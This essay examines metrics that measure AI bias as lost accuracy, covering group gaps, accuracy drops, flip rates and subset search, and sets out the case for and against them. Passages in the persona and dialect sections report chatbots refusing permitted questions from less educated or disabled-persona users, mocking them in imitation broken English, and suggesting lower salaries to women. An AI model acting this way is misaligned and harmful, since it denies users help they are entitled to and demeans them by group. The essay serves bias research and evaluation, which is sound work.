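# Measuring bias as a loss of accuracy: what such metrics detect, what they miss, and the alternatives

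## What it means to measure bias as a loss of performance

An AI system is biased, in the everyday sense, when its output depends on something that should not matter, such as a person's name, sex or accent, or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. One of the most common ways to measure this is to check whether the system gets worse at its task. A performance-based bias metric counts bias only as a loss of task performance, either for a group of people or under a changed input. Critics object that such metrics miss every bias that does not lower the system's score.

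Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, asked ChatGPT to suggest five simple projects for "ece", varying only the user's name it had on file. The abbreviation can stand for electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education, so either reading is fair. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user was named Anthony and about half the time when the user was named Ashley. Across the whole study, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between groups of names.

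A bias test that compares accuracy would find nothing here, so Eloundou and colleagues added a different measure. They used a judge model, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models, to classify whether giving one response in a pair to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype. They hid which response had gone to which group. The score for a request is the share of pairs that fit the stereotype minus the share that fit it in reverse, so that chance variation cancels out.

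Suppose the judge marked as a stereotype every pair with engineering for Anthony and teaching for Ashley. Such pairs would make up about 47.5% of all random pairs (0.95 × 0.5) and the reverse pairs about 2.5% (0.05 × 0.5). The score would be about 0.45, where 0 means the name makes no difference on balance. If both readings of "ece" count as correct, the difference in accuracy would be 0.

Cases this stark are rare. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains for older models. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 still includes a test of this kind, a first-person fairness evaluation.

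Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, meaning the answers that a test treats as correct, also called its labels. The "ece" request has no ground truth unless somebody records what the user meant. An Ashley who studies electrical engineering gets the wrong projects about half the time, and an Anthony on the same course gets them one time in twenty. If the test recorded what each user meant, it would show an accuracy gap of roughly 45 points among engineering students. The same behaviour can count as a large bias or as none, depending on which answers the test treats as correct.

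### The group gap

The simplest performance-based metric is the group gap, the difference in accuracy or error rate between groups of people:

group gap = error rate of the group − error rate of a reference group

For example, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Dutch speech recognition systems by their word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. One system was trained only on adult native speakers. Its word error rate was 9.5% on read speech from such speakers, compared with 27.7% for older adults, 41.6% for native children and 57.2% for non-native adults. The gap between non-native adults and the adult native speakers is 47.7 percentage points. Some researchers instead use the best-scoring group as the reference. Among the groups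 outside the training data, that was native teenagers, at 21.5%, which reduces the gap for non-native adults to 35.7 points.

The gap between groups can be small even when a system performs badly for all of them. Patel and colleagues also tested the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on conversational speech. It got 54.1% of words wrong for adult native speakers and an average of 55.7% for the other five groups, an average gap of 1.6 percentage points. They then trained it further on adult native speech. Errors fell to 22.7% for adult native speakers and to an average of 48.6% for the others. The gap rose to 25.9 points, although four of those five groups had fewer errors than before. Because the gap measures only the difference between groups, it needs to be reported with the error rates themselves.

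In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) apply the same subtraction to models that take images and text together. Their metric is the error rate on images of men minus the error rate on images of women, so a negative value means more errors on women. In one task, the model sees a person at work and completes a phrase with "his" or "her", with human labels of the person's perceived gender as ground truth. MiniCPM-o 2.6, one of the six models, had a gap of −27.5 points. Adding eight example images of women to the prompt changed the gap to +27.2, chiefly because examples of one gender raise the errors on the other.

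In a captioning task, where the error was naming the wrong gender, the same model's gender gap was under a tenth of a point on the larger of two datasets. Standard scores for caption quality stayed stable even where the gender gap changed. A caption can score well on these measures and still call a woman a man, so a performance-based metric also depends on which aspect of performance is scored.

### The accuracy drop

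Other metrics keep the people fixed and change the input. A perturbation test changes a feature that should not matter and compares the results before and after. Its performance-based version is the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = accuracy on the original inputs − accuracy on the changed inputs

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before the change and 74 after it, the accuracy drop is 6 points.

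*Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) applies such a test to nationality. It takes the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of questions that can draw stereotyped answers from a model, and replaces explicit nationalities with names that suggest them. It then measures accuracy and a separate bias score for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models could make fewer stereotyped errors with names than with explicit nationalities, but some remained. The feature being tested doesn't have to be social. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that just reordering the options in multiple-choice tests changed language models' accuracy by 13 to 75 points.

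A perturbation test can also do without accuracy. The flip rate is the share of answers that change under a perturbation, whether or not they become wrong. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, write it as

flip rate = (number of cases where the answer to the original differs from the answer to the changed version) ÷ (number of cases)

This formula does not use ground truth. One of their examples is a pair of identical résumés, one from "James Smith" and one from "Jamal Washington". If the model recommends an interview for James only, that counts as a flip, regardless of who deserved the interview. In the test with 100 questions, a drop of 6 points means that at least six answers changed, but more may have.

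Flip rates are also affected by noise. When Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or single synonyms, about 5% of decisions still flipped. Swapping names and other demographic details flipped 2.2% on average across eleven models, which is below that baseline and so isn't evidence of demographic bias in the average model. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a much higher rate in medicine, where 20.3% of answers to exam questions changed when short descriptions of race and sex were put in front of the questions. But they compared each answer with a single answer to the plain question, at a setting that makes a model's output vary from run to run. Their template also added an age, and sometimes produced nonsense such as a 45-year-old man who presents with a 25-year-old woman. Random variation and garbled questions probably account for some of the 20.3%.

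Even so, flip rate and accuracy are different quantities. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests models that grade call-centre staff. In that study, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini have similar accuracy, at 79.5% and 81.2%, but their flip rates are 10.9% and 6.3%.

### The search for low-scoring subsets

Group gaps and perturbation tests require somebody to decide in advance which groups or features to check, and often nobody knows. For instance, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to look for chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. They tend to fail on patients who have no drain yet, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Hospital records may not list which X-rays show a drain, so a tester may not be able to simply compare error rates with and without one.

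Subset search looks for such groups automatically. In the definition that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give, a model underperforms on a subset of the data when

accuracy on the subset < accuracy on the rest − ε

where ε is a margin that the tester picks. In their experiments it was 10 points.

Domino, the search method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, first turns each image or recording into a list of numbers that places it in the same space as written text, close to phrases with a similar meaning. It then groups the inputs using these numbers, the model's predictions and the correct labels, so that each group collects similar examples on which the model makes similar mistakes. Finally, it describes each group with the phrase that lies closest to it. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model for which they already knew the weak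 subset. It found the subset in 36% of them, about 12 percentage points better than earlier methods.

The tester no longer has to name the groups, but still has to supply the correct answers. Some of the weak subsets in the Domino experiments had more labeling mistakes than the rest of the data. A model may score badly on such a subset partly because the labels are wrong.

All three metrics subtract one score from another, so the result is zero whenever the two scores are equal, regardless of what the system wrote to or about anyone. They detect a bias only if it causes more wrong answers, according to the test's answer key, on one side of the comparison than on the other.

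### Three kinds of harm

How much that restriction matters depends on the harm. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, distinguish quality-of-service, allocational and representational harms. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others. The Dutch speech recogniser is a pure case. The gap between groups comes close to measuring the harm itself, because a non-native speaker whose words are transcribed wrongly more than half the time has a worse product.

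An allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs or credit. Jamal Washington's missing interview is an example. Accuracy is a less direct measure of this harm, since employers rarely have a correct list of who deserves an interview. They may have records of past decisions, but a test that uses those as ground truth also includes any prejudice that went into them.

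A representational harm stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, regardless of any decision that follows. According to many of the human raters consulted by Eloundou and colleagues, one example is a chatbot that interprets "ece" as early childhood education when the user is called Ashley. Often the system does not perform worse on any task, so there is no difference in scores to measure. But if Ashley studies engineering, the stereotyped answer is also poor service.

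### A definition and its exceptions

Many researchers nevertheless define bias in general in terms of performance. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 273 papers, defines sociodemographic bias as "the difference in model performance across social groups", a definition it draws from earlier work. Patel and colleagues write that differences in performance between groups of speakers are called bias in machine learning. Xiang and colleagues call comparing performance between subgroups a natural strategy for quantifying bias. These are only three works, but they come from research on text, speech and images, and none of them treats the definition as controversial.

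The survey does not keep to this definition, however. Shortly after restating it, Gupta and colleagues write that a model that associates "Caucasian man" with "handsome" and "African-American man" with "angry" shows "a clear indication of bias". Most readers will agree, but the example includes no task, ground truth or accuracy for either group. A model could make both associations and still answer questions about white and black men equally well.

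Gupta and colleagues seem more likely to regard the association as bias in its own right, as most people would, than as only a symptom of bias, where the bias itself is a difference in performance that the association will cause somewhere else. If so, their definition is too narrow for what they mean. The word "indication" allows the second reading, but the survey's own review of the evidence makes that reading hard to maintain. The survey cites studies which find that associations measured inside a model correlate poorly with bias in real applications, and others which find that internal and external measures of bias do not correlate with each other. On this evidence, the association would be a weak sign of lost performance.

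Their classification of metrics points the same way. They sort the field into four families, and the definition fits only one of them well.

| Family of metric | What researchers compare | Does it need ground truth for a task? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | How close words such as "nurse" and "female" lie in the model's internal representation | No |
| Probing | What a second, simpler classifier can read off the model's internal states, such as a person's gender | No, though the classifier needs labels of its own |
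| Performance-based | Accuracy or error rates between groups, or between original and altered data | Yes |
| Prompt-based | Responses to sentences in which only the group or another protected attribute changes | Only in some versions |

The categories of bias metrics overlap. Gupta and colleagues class some tests that swap demographic terms and record the change in accuracy as prompt-based metrics, although a drop in accuracy is also a loss of performance. They are clear, however, that representational harm is the main concern of question-answering sets and other tests built from sentence templates, but not of performance-based metrics.

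### Bias as a problem in itself and as a cause of error

People may look for bias because finding it serves another aim, or because they think bias matters in itself. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the first kind of reason for subset search. Once developers know where a model underperforms, they can change the training data or the training method to make it more robust. Somebody else may want to know whether a hospital's software treats black and white patients alike because unequal treatment is wrong, even if the answer improved no model. Ziems and colleagues lean towards this second attitude when they describe human-centred design as an approach that does not treat accuracy as the ultimate goal.

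This distinction underlies the charge that performance-based metrics treat detecting bias as only a means to better performance. But the choice of metric does not reveal why someone is measuring bias. A public broadcaster might track word error rates by accent because it thinks every citizen deserves to be understood, and a bank might count flips in its loan decisions only to avoid lawsuits.

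## The case for measuring bias by its effect on performance

Many researchers who measure bias as lost accuracy do so out of concern for the people who get the wrong answers. No single author sets out the whole case for performance-based metrics, so this section assembles it from the work of people who use them, several of whom also use other measures. They argue that worse service is itself a harm, that an answer key limits the influence of the tester's own opinions, that tests without a real task are unreliable, and that a drop in accuracy can reveal a bias that doesn't show in a model's answers to direct questions about it.

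### Worse service as an injury

People mostly use chatbots to get something done, such as finding out about a product or solving a homework problem. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) bases its method on this point. If a chatbot serves a customer badly because of their dialect, the customer is worse off even if the reply contains nothing offensive.

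Their audit method is to pick a chatbot, collect questions its users are likely to ask, rewrite them in other dialects, send every version to the chatbot and compare the answers. What counts as a good answer depends on the product. Refusing to answer directly is bad service from a shopping assistant but may be good from a tutor whose job is to let pupils find the solution.

Harvey and colleagues tried this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard American English according to the documented grammar of other dialects. They also made versions with typos and versions without capitals or punctuation. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English. One rule that stood out lets speakers of African American and Singaporean English leave out the verb "to be", as in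 "This jacket machine washable?" When questions about a specific product contained the verb, Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6%). When the verb was missing, in 25 of 36 cases (69%) Rufus searched for other products instead of answering.

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the same program on a much larger scale. They rewrote multiple-choice questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English, and left the answer options unchanged. The questions came from the standard tests BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects, from accounting to religion). They gave the questions to Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini.

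Pan and colleagues focus on questions that a model answered correctly in standard English, because if it gets the dialect version wrong, it was capable of better. They single out Singaporean and African American English, for which accuracy on these questions fell by about 5 to 16.7 points on BoolQ and about 7 to 21.6 on MMLU, depending on the model. Accuracy fell about as much for Indian English. On SciQ, the easiest test, it fell by no more than 3.6 points for any dialect.

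These figures overstate how much worse the service is. The selected questions are the ones the model answered correctly in standard English, so its score on them starts at 100% and can only fall. If a model guessed at random among four options, its score on the questions it got right would fall from 100% to about 25% when it was asked them again in the same words. Gemma 2B is not far from guessing on MMLU. It gets 34.1% of the questions right in both standard and Singaporean English, although 21.5% of its right answers in standard English, about 850, turn wrong in Singaporean English. Roughly as many change from wrong to right.

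Across all questions, accuracy falls by at most 5.6 points on BoolQ and 2.8 on MMLU. These figures are the better estimate of the harm, because users care how often the answers are right and have no reason to care more about the questions a model happens to get right in standard English. The larger figures are closer to a flip rate that counts only changes from right to wrong.

Losses of a few points persist in much newer models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming, each written in both standard and African American English. All eight did worse in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the African American English versions. Its error rate therefore rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, which is about a third more mistakes.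 Without step-by-step reasoning, it solved 63.3% and 59.6%.

The drop in accuracy seems to come from the dialect in particular, not from unusual text in general. Yang tested this by making random changes to the characters in the standard questions, and also by translating the questions into other languages. On a set of smaller open models, these changes lowered accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.23 points, while African American English lowered it by 3.09.

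Measuring the loss of accuracy also helps developers look for its causes. Pan and colleagues applied grammar rules one at a time and found three that each accounted, alone, for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where they applied: leaving out "to be" before a noun, using "y'all" for "you", and using "it" for "there", as in "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid". Yang used accuracy to test another possible cause, the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. When nine models had to read every text character by character, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so the way a tokenizer splits dialect words can't be the whole explanation.

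Models can also infer who is asking from cues other than dialect. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography. The published version appeared in 2026, but the models date from 2024. A language model wrote most of the biographies for these comparisons, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures, so real users may see smaller differences.

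### An answer key as a check on the tester

When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users. Some examples are hard to dispute, such as a reply in imitation broken English. But the percentage depends on what the three researchers regarded as condescending, and other readers might get a different number. Anyone who counts the refusals and wrong answers again, however, should get the same totals.

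This is a considerable advantage in a field where people disagree about what is offensive. One SciQ question is which disease occurs when the blood has too little haemoglobin. The answer is anaemia in every dialect, and people with opposite views on race or gender can agree on it, but a critic can always dispute what a judge model counts as a harmful stereotype.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, concentrate on questions where the user's identity should not affect the quality of the answer. They told models "I am", followed by one of 18 identities, such as a teenager, a Hindu or somebody with a PhD. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA differed by up to 3.8% between identities. The model seems to have had the facts available each time, because a classifier using its internal states could tell true answers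 from false ones with 86–87% accuracy, whichever identity the user had stated.

To sum up the differences in one number, Zhang and colleagues use a measure called personalization bias:

personalization bias = average distance between each identity's score and the mean score of all identities

If the scores for three identities are 80, 82 and 84, their distances from the mean of 82 are 2, 0 and 2, and the personalization bias is the average of those distances, about 1.3 points. The bias was below 1 point for most combinations of model and test, but it reached 4.5 for gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on a harder version of MMLU. Researchers can see that something is wrong in that case without deciding which identities deserve protection.

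But an answer key also contains judgements. Harvey and colleagues had to decide to count an answer from Rufus as correct if it points to relevant text on the product page. In one test that Zhang and colleagues use, the right response to a harmful request is to refuse it, so somebody had to decide which requests are harmful. The argument is therefore strong for factual questions and weaker for decisions such as whom to interview, where the answer key may itself reflect prejudice.

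### Tests without a real task

Many bias tests never ask a model to do anything a user would ask for. One common method compares the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) checked whether this method agrees with a somewhat more realistic one when both cover the same stereotypes. They took the stereotypes from WinoQueer, a dataset based on a survey of LGBTQ+ people.

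The token-probability test compares a stereotyped sentence about a minority with the same sentence about the majority. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the sentence about the minority a higher probability, so 50% is ideal. In the textual-entailment test, the model must decide whether a statement such as "Sarah is pansexual" implies, contradicts or leaves open a second statement, such as "Sarah lacks moral fiber". The unbiased answer is always that the first statement leaves the second open.

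The two tests hardly agreed. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning the entailment results into a score and compared each with the token-probability scores. The highest R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, was 0.328. A large version of BERT, an early language model from Google, was trained further on news about LGBTQ+ people to reduce its bias. Its token-probability score improved from 70.7 to 58.5, but its entailment score worsened from 63.2 to 79.5. A developer who ran only the token-probability test would have thought the training had worked.

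The study's models are old and small, the largest with 1.6 billion parameters, so newer ones may behave differently. Most of the eight entailment scores did not agree well with each other either, so the more realistic test was not clearly more reliable. Felkner and colleagues conclude that neither kind of test is better in all cases. They recommend using both, along with tests of the finished system on its actual task, so they would keep the tests that someone who favors accuracy-based metrics might want to drop.

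Ungless (2024), in the University of Edinburgh seminar *Measuring Bias is Pointless*, goes further and argues that existing measures of bias in language technology do not consistently measure what they claim to, and that the people around a model bring in their own biases. Ungless concludes that measuring bias in the abstract is pointless and that researchers should study harms in a specific use, together with the people affected. This is an argument for context, which an accuracy test can lack as easily as any other test. For example, few people ask a chatbot MMLU questions in Singaporean English. If researchers asked Claude's less educated users what had harmed them, some would probably mention the mockery before the wrong answers.

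Harvey and colleagues raise a similar objection to using old tweets to look for covert prejudice against African American English. In one such test, researchers told a model that the author of a tweet had committed a crime and asked it to choose between life in prison and the death penalty. Its answer is weak evidence of how a shopping assistant will treat customers. Each tweet was also paired with a version in standard English, but in over 10% of the pairs the original contained more swear words, so a model might be reacting to the swearing. The questions for Rufus came from lists that Amazon had published, some of them from real shoppers, so that audit matches actual use much better.

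Current models are also sensitive to how a test is laid out. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave two fairness tests to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied only the format of the answer options and whether the model stated its answer before or after its reasons, which made 22 versions. For a typical model and category of question, these choices accounted for 55% to 90% of the variation in scores, depending on which score was used. The rest was variation between repeated runs, so the figures do not show that format matters more than the choice of model. The models' rankings also changed between versions, and in some categories models moved between first and last place.

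Tang and colleagues also report that the most and least biased scores of one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, differed by a factor of up to 57. The factor is so high because the smaller score was almost zero; the larger was only 0.122 on a scale from −1 to 1. Still, whether someone reported a bias would have depended on which version of the test they used.

This finding is a problem for defenders of accuracy because one of the two tests, BBQ, has correct answers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that accuracy itself depends on the order of the options, so having correct answers does not make a test reliable. Tang and colleagues propose instead to measure how models treat each other in conversation, regardless of whether any model's answer is correct.

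### A bias that appears only in the score

Another way to test a model for prejudice is to ask it directly. When asked in 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 replied that disability has nothing to do with ability in mathematics. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) then told the model to answer questions as a physically disabled person (this is not the Gupta who led the survey of bias research). Across 24 tests, its score was on average 33% lower than when it answered as an able-bodied person. This drop is relative, like going from 60% of answers right to 40%. The difference was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 tests.

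When the model was given a physically disabled persona, 58% of its errors were refusals to answer, sometimes because it said a physically disabled person cannot do calculations. Anyone who read the transcripts would notice these refusals without an answer key. The better argument for measuring accuracy comes from the questions the model did answer. On college mathematics questions that it answered as both a Trump supporter and an Obama supporter, it scored 39% lower as the Trump supporter. A wrong calculation need not contain a stereotype, so a search for offensive language could miss this bias.

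The drop is less clear evidence of how the model treats users. One of the three prompts told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona, which invites assumptions about what such a person can do. The model's assumptions were prejudiced, but a disabled person who asked the same questions would not necessarily have got worse answers. The accuracy drop here is mainly a symptom of the bias, which is the assumption that disabled people are bad at mathematics, law and history.

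Gupta and colleagues tested 19 personas on four models. They found bias against 80% of the personas in their main version of ChatGPT-3.5 and against 42% in GPT-4 Turbo, the least biased of the four. These percentages are weaker evidence than the result for disability, because a persona counted as affected if its score fell significantly on just one of the 24 tests. With so many comparisons, some drops may be due to chance.

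Two years later, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* and found almost no significant differences between personas. They gave personas to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B and tested them on 18 subjects from MMLU. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, and only 2 after a correction for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 36 could have come up by chance. However, this was not an exact replication, since none of the personas was disabled and the prompts did not ask the model to imitate anyone's abilities. With 100 questions per comparison, the experiment could also easily have missed a gap of a few points. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement is due to better models and how much to milder prompts.

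The same four models were clearly biased on other tasks. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked them what salary a user should request in a job negotiation, the suggestions differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between personas (27.8%), and were often lower for women than for men. An accuracy test couldn't include this question, because there is no correct salary to request. In another experiment, the models marked a user's answers to exam questions. Wherever the results differed significantly by sex, the models marked answers right more often if the user was a woman, including answers that were wrong. This raises a model's accuracy on women's correct answers but lowers it on their wrong ones, and the two effects can cancel out in an overall score.

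So lost performance is a real form of bias, and sometimes the only visible sign of a prejudice, but that doesn't mean all bias is lost performance. The customer whom Rufus misunderstands gives us a reason to count wrong answers, but not to ignore a low salary suggestion. An answer key makes some biases easier to measure without dispute, but biases that are harder to measure can still exist. If Claude had mocked its less educated users but answered all their questions correctly, a measure of accuracy would have missed the bias.

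## The case against: bias detection as a means rather than a goal

Critics complain that performance-based metrics miss every bias that costs no accuracy, and that they turn the search for bias into a means to better performance. No single work sets out the whole argument. Put together from the separate points that critics make, it goes like this:

1. A performance-based metric reports a bias only if the system scores worse for one group than for another, or worse after a change in the input than before it.
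2. Some biases do not make any of these scores worse.
3. So the metric cannot report those biases.
4. If somebody wants to remove bias only because it lowers performance, the reason lapses when a bias costs no performance. It turns into a reason to keep the bias when removing it would cost some.
5. Some biases of this kind are wrong, and developers ought to remove them anyway.
6. So lost performance cannot be the only reason to remove bias.

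Steps 1 to 3 make up the detection claim, and steps 4 to 6 the ethical claim.

Machine translation illustrates all of step 4. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, quote a sentence from a 2020 paper by Saunders and Byrne: "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy." A human translator would take "she" to be the doctor, but a system trained mostly on male doctors may choose the masculine word for "doctor". Correcting this error raises the score. If the sentence is only "The doctor was busy" and the test accepts either gender, a system that always chooses the masculine loses no points, and a developer who cares only about the score has no reason to change it. If the test instead accepts only the form that a human translator chose, and 80% of those are masculine, always choosing the masculine gets 80% of these words right while choosing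 at random gets 50%, so the same developer has a reason to keep the bias.

The detection claim can be true when the ethical claim does not apply. A broadcaster that tracks word error rates by accent out of respect for every citizen will still miss any bias that causes no errors. The reverse can also happen. A bank that counts flipped loan decisions only to avoid lawsuits has an instrumental reason, meaning one that only serves another aim, but its metric can detect biases that do not reduce accuracy.

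A rule that uses a metric can make people's actions conditional on accuracy, even though the metric cannot make their reasons conditional on it. If a company delays a new model only when it is more than five points less accurate for some group than for others, then a model that stereotypes people without making errors is released on time, whatever the staff think about stereotypes.

*AccessEval* (2025) uses a threshold of this kind to measure bias about disability. It compares answers to a neutral question with answers to a version that mentions a disability, and reports the share of pairs in which the second answer scores at least 5% lower. If the neutral answer scores 0.80, an answer of 0.75 counts as biased, but an answer of 0.90 does not, although it is twice as far from the neutral one. The scores measure how positive the answer is, how much regard it shows for people, and how a judge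 model rates it, so none of them is accuracy in the strict sense. An answer that gushes about how inspiring disabled people are could therefore count as unbiased, and any metric that counts only losses has the same gap, whatever it scores.

### Bias relative to a norm

Both claims assume that a bias can exist without a loss of accuracy. The philosophers Danks and London (2017) explain how in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. They use "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, among others, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both professions have a statistical bias. Whether either has a moral bias depends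 on how people ought to get these jobs, which the percentages don't show.

Performance standards and moral standards can also conflict. Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* describes a model that helps to allocate healthcare and so affects the health of the future population. Its developers might train it on data that reflect the population they want rather than the one that exists, which would introduce a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. Danks and London conclude that choosing between a system that is unbiased by performance standards and one that is unbiased by moral standards requires judging which matters more.

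Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, show how much a developer decides before anyone measures accuracy. Imagine a university that wants a model to predict which applicants will succeed, and must first define success. If it chooses first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, the model may recommend fewer of them than if the university had chosen second-year grades. Each model could predict its own target equally well for every group, so comparing error rates would reveal no bias in either model and would not help the university choose between them.

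*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes a similar case in Toronto. When children attended school online in 2020, school boards assigned them to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order. The boards had not hired enough teachers, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The bias came from using the alphabetical order, which was presumably correct, to allocate scarce teachers. The same sorting would do no harm in an exam hall where every row has the same desks and lighting.

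On this account, anybody who measures bias as lost accuracy has already chosen a norm. Many give no argument for the choice, as in the survey by Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, which defines bias as a difference in performance between social groups. Others defend it. Harvey and colleagues, who audited Amazon's shopping assistant, argued on moral grounds that wrong answers should count because bad service leaves the customer worse off.

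Another objection comes from a critical review of the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias*, which similarly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm. The review, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, argues that people can make systematic mistakes without being biased. One example, which Kelly also discusses, is somebody who always makes the same slip in long division. Another is a basketball referee who gets a rule wrong in the same way for both teams, so that the calls are inaccurate but don't favor anyone.

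If the reviewer is right, a loss of accuracy does not by itself amount to bias, which counts against the accuracy drop more than against the group gap. It seems odd to call a model biased because it does worse when a question contains typos, unless some group makes more typos than others. The group gap would be zero for the referee, provided the bad calls hurt both teams equally. The standard behind the group gap is equal accuracy across groups, and equality between groups is, or at least can be, a moral demand. Critics would therefore be wrong to say that the group gap leaves morality out, though they are right that it covers only one kind of equal treatment.

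### The reasons researchers give

The best-known evidence on whether researchers look for bias only to improve performance comes from *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 146 papers on bias in systems that process written language. It found that 32% had no apparent normative concern, meaning no view about what is right or wrong, and that these papers often focused on performance instead. Saunders and Byrne, for example, complain that unbalanced training data lead to "translations with identifiable errors".

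The figure of 32% may overstate how many of these authors had no ethical aim. It matches the share of papers (47 of 146) in a category that Blodgett and colleagues call questionable correlations, which covers papers that raise concerns about links between a system's behaviour and language typical of a group. A paper could belong to several of the six categories (the counts add up to 222), so if the 32% refers to this category, some of the 47 papers may also have stated an ethical aim.

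Ethics and performance are also hard to separate. Saunders and Byrne go on to say that translations are better for sentences about men, which a reader could easily take as a complaint about unfairness. Blodgett and colleagues themselves list differences in performance between social groups as a representational harm.

Two later reviews found similar habits. *Moving beyond harm. A critical review of how NLP research approaches discrimination* (Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner, 2025) sampled 50 papers at random from 207 published in 2022 in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research. More than two thirds described the problem in ethical terms, but only 22 tried even once to explain their ethical claims, and only 25 cited any non-technical work on the subject. In all but one, the main contribution was a technical solution or a way to measure bias.

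Ghosh and Wilson selected 189 papers spanning ten years and four publication venues, including the ACL Anthology. Of these, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias; 61 of the 155 gave only examples of biased behaviour, and the other 94 defined or evaluated bias purely by a formula. They found just three papers that explicitly referred to Blodgett and colleagues' call for clearer definitions when defining bias.

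None of the three reviews counted how many papers measure bias as lost accuracy, and a purely mathematical definition of bias need not involve accuracy. One paper that Ghosh and Wilson quote defines gender bias in image search as the difference between the number of images of each gender in the results, which can be calculated without any correct answers. The reviews therefore support a weaker conclusion than some critics want, namely that many researchers have measured bias without explaining what is wrong with it, and that some have done so mainly for the sake of performance.

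The same evidence shows that a good motive does not guarantee a suitable metric. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers, 30 of which mentioned allocational harms, such as unfair hiring, as a motivation. Only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing such harms.

Defenders of performance-based metrics can also reply that instrumental reasons lead companies to fix biases. A shop whose assistant misunderstands Singaporean English loses sales, so it has a reason to fix the assistant even if its managers have never thought about the status of dialects. The customer gets the same improvement whatever the motive. The prospect of losing sales might also persuade companies that would ignore a moral appeal. But a shop has less commercial reason to fix a bias against a group that rarely buys from it.

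Schulz and colleagues consider a related objection, that a purely technical approach to discrimination would be fine if it worked. They reply that immense research effort has still produced no technical solutions, perhaps because researchers treat a social problem as a technical one. This seems too sweeping for cases such as a mistranslated pronoun, where a developer can check whether the new translation is right. It is more convincing where people disagree about what counts as discrimination. Schulz and colleagues argue that everybody can agree on what it means for an automatic door to operate safely, but society has no such agreement about discrimination, so engineers have no settled goal.

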